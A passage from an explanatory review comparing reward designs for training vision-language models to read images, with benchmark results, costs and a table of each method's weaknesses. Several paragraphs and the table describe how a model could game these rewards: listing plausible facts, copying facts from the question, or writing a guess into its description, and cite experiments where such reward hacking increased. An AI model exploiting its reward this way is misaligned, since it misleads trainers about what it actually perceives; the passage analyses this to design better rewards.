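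Xiao and colleagues checked extracted facts by hand and found that 96 per cent were accurate. They trained on only 1,442 problems and report better results on most benchmarks than several strong models, including one trained on 200,000 examples. In Li, Yu and colleagues' tests, Perception-R1 averaged 45.2, compared with 41.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL without further training and 50.7 for answer-only training on 47,000 questions. The training sets differ too much for these scores to show which reward is better.

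#### Stating facts without looking

The formula rewards true facts but does not penalize false ones. A model could therefore list many plausible lengths and angles and be rewarded for any that match. The judge might reject a response that contradicts itself, and the repetition penalty discourages one form of padding, but neither checks every claim the model makes about the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues showed this danger in experiments where rewarding evidence by keyword increased reward hacking.

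A model can also copy the required facts from the question or infer them from other facts in the text, so the reward trains perception only if the image is the sole source of those facts. The reward may also penalise good solutions, because a model that solves the problem another way may not need to mention the facts that the stronger model used.

*VTPerception-R1* (2025) separately rewards coverage of important facts from the image and from the text, and adds a reward for reasoning that is consistent with both. This suits problems that need both channels, though it still depends on a correct list of what each one contains.

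### What each approach needs

The approaches differ most in the preparation they need and in how a model could exploit them.

| Approach | Needed in advance | Extra work during training | Likely way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs | A program that draws scenes and knows the answers | None | Unintended differences between the drawings |
| Sufficient description | Questions with known answers | A second answer for each response | Writing a guess into the description |
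| Checked facts | Facts from a stronger model's solutions | A judge for each response | Listing likely facts or copying them from the question |

Constructed pairs take little extra work to use once the program that generates them exists, because the training algorithm and reward stay the same. Ye and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question for their check, but they used it only to describe the questions, not in training. The main drawback is limited range, since a program for coordinate plots produces only coordinate plots.

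Rewarding descriptions works with any question that has a known answer, including questions about photographs. In Li, Yu and colleagues' training, the second pass increased the time for 20 steps by 24 per cent, from about 10.5 to 13 hours, without extra processors. They estimate that a commercial model as judge would more than double the cost, while a local judge would take up at least one GPU. Checked facts give the most detailed feedback, but they require both a judge and a stronger model that already reads the images well.

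Task design and reward design can work together. On a pair like the K8 drawings, a model that guesses from the question alone would write the same coordinate into both descriptions, so at least one would fail the check. Constructed pairs would therefore close the main loophole in rewarding descriptions, and the description reward might give the model more feedback once it answers most questions correctly. Ye and colleagues kept the standard reward throughout, so their experiments don't show whether the combination would work better than constructed pairs alone.
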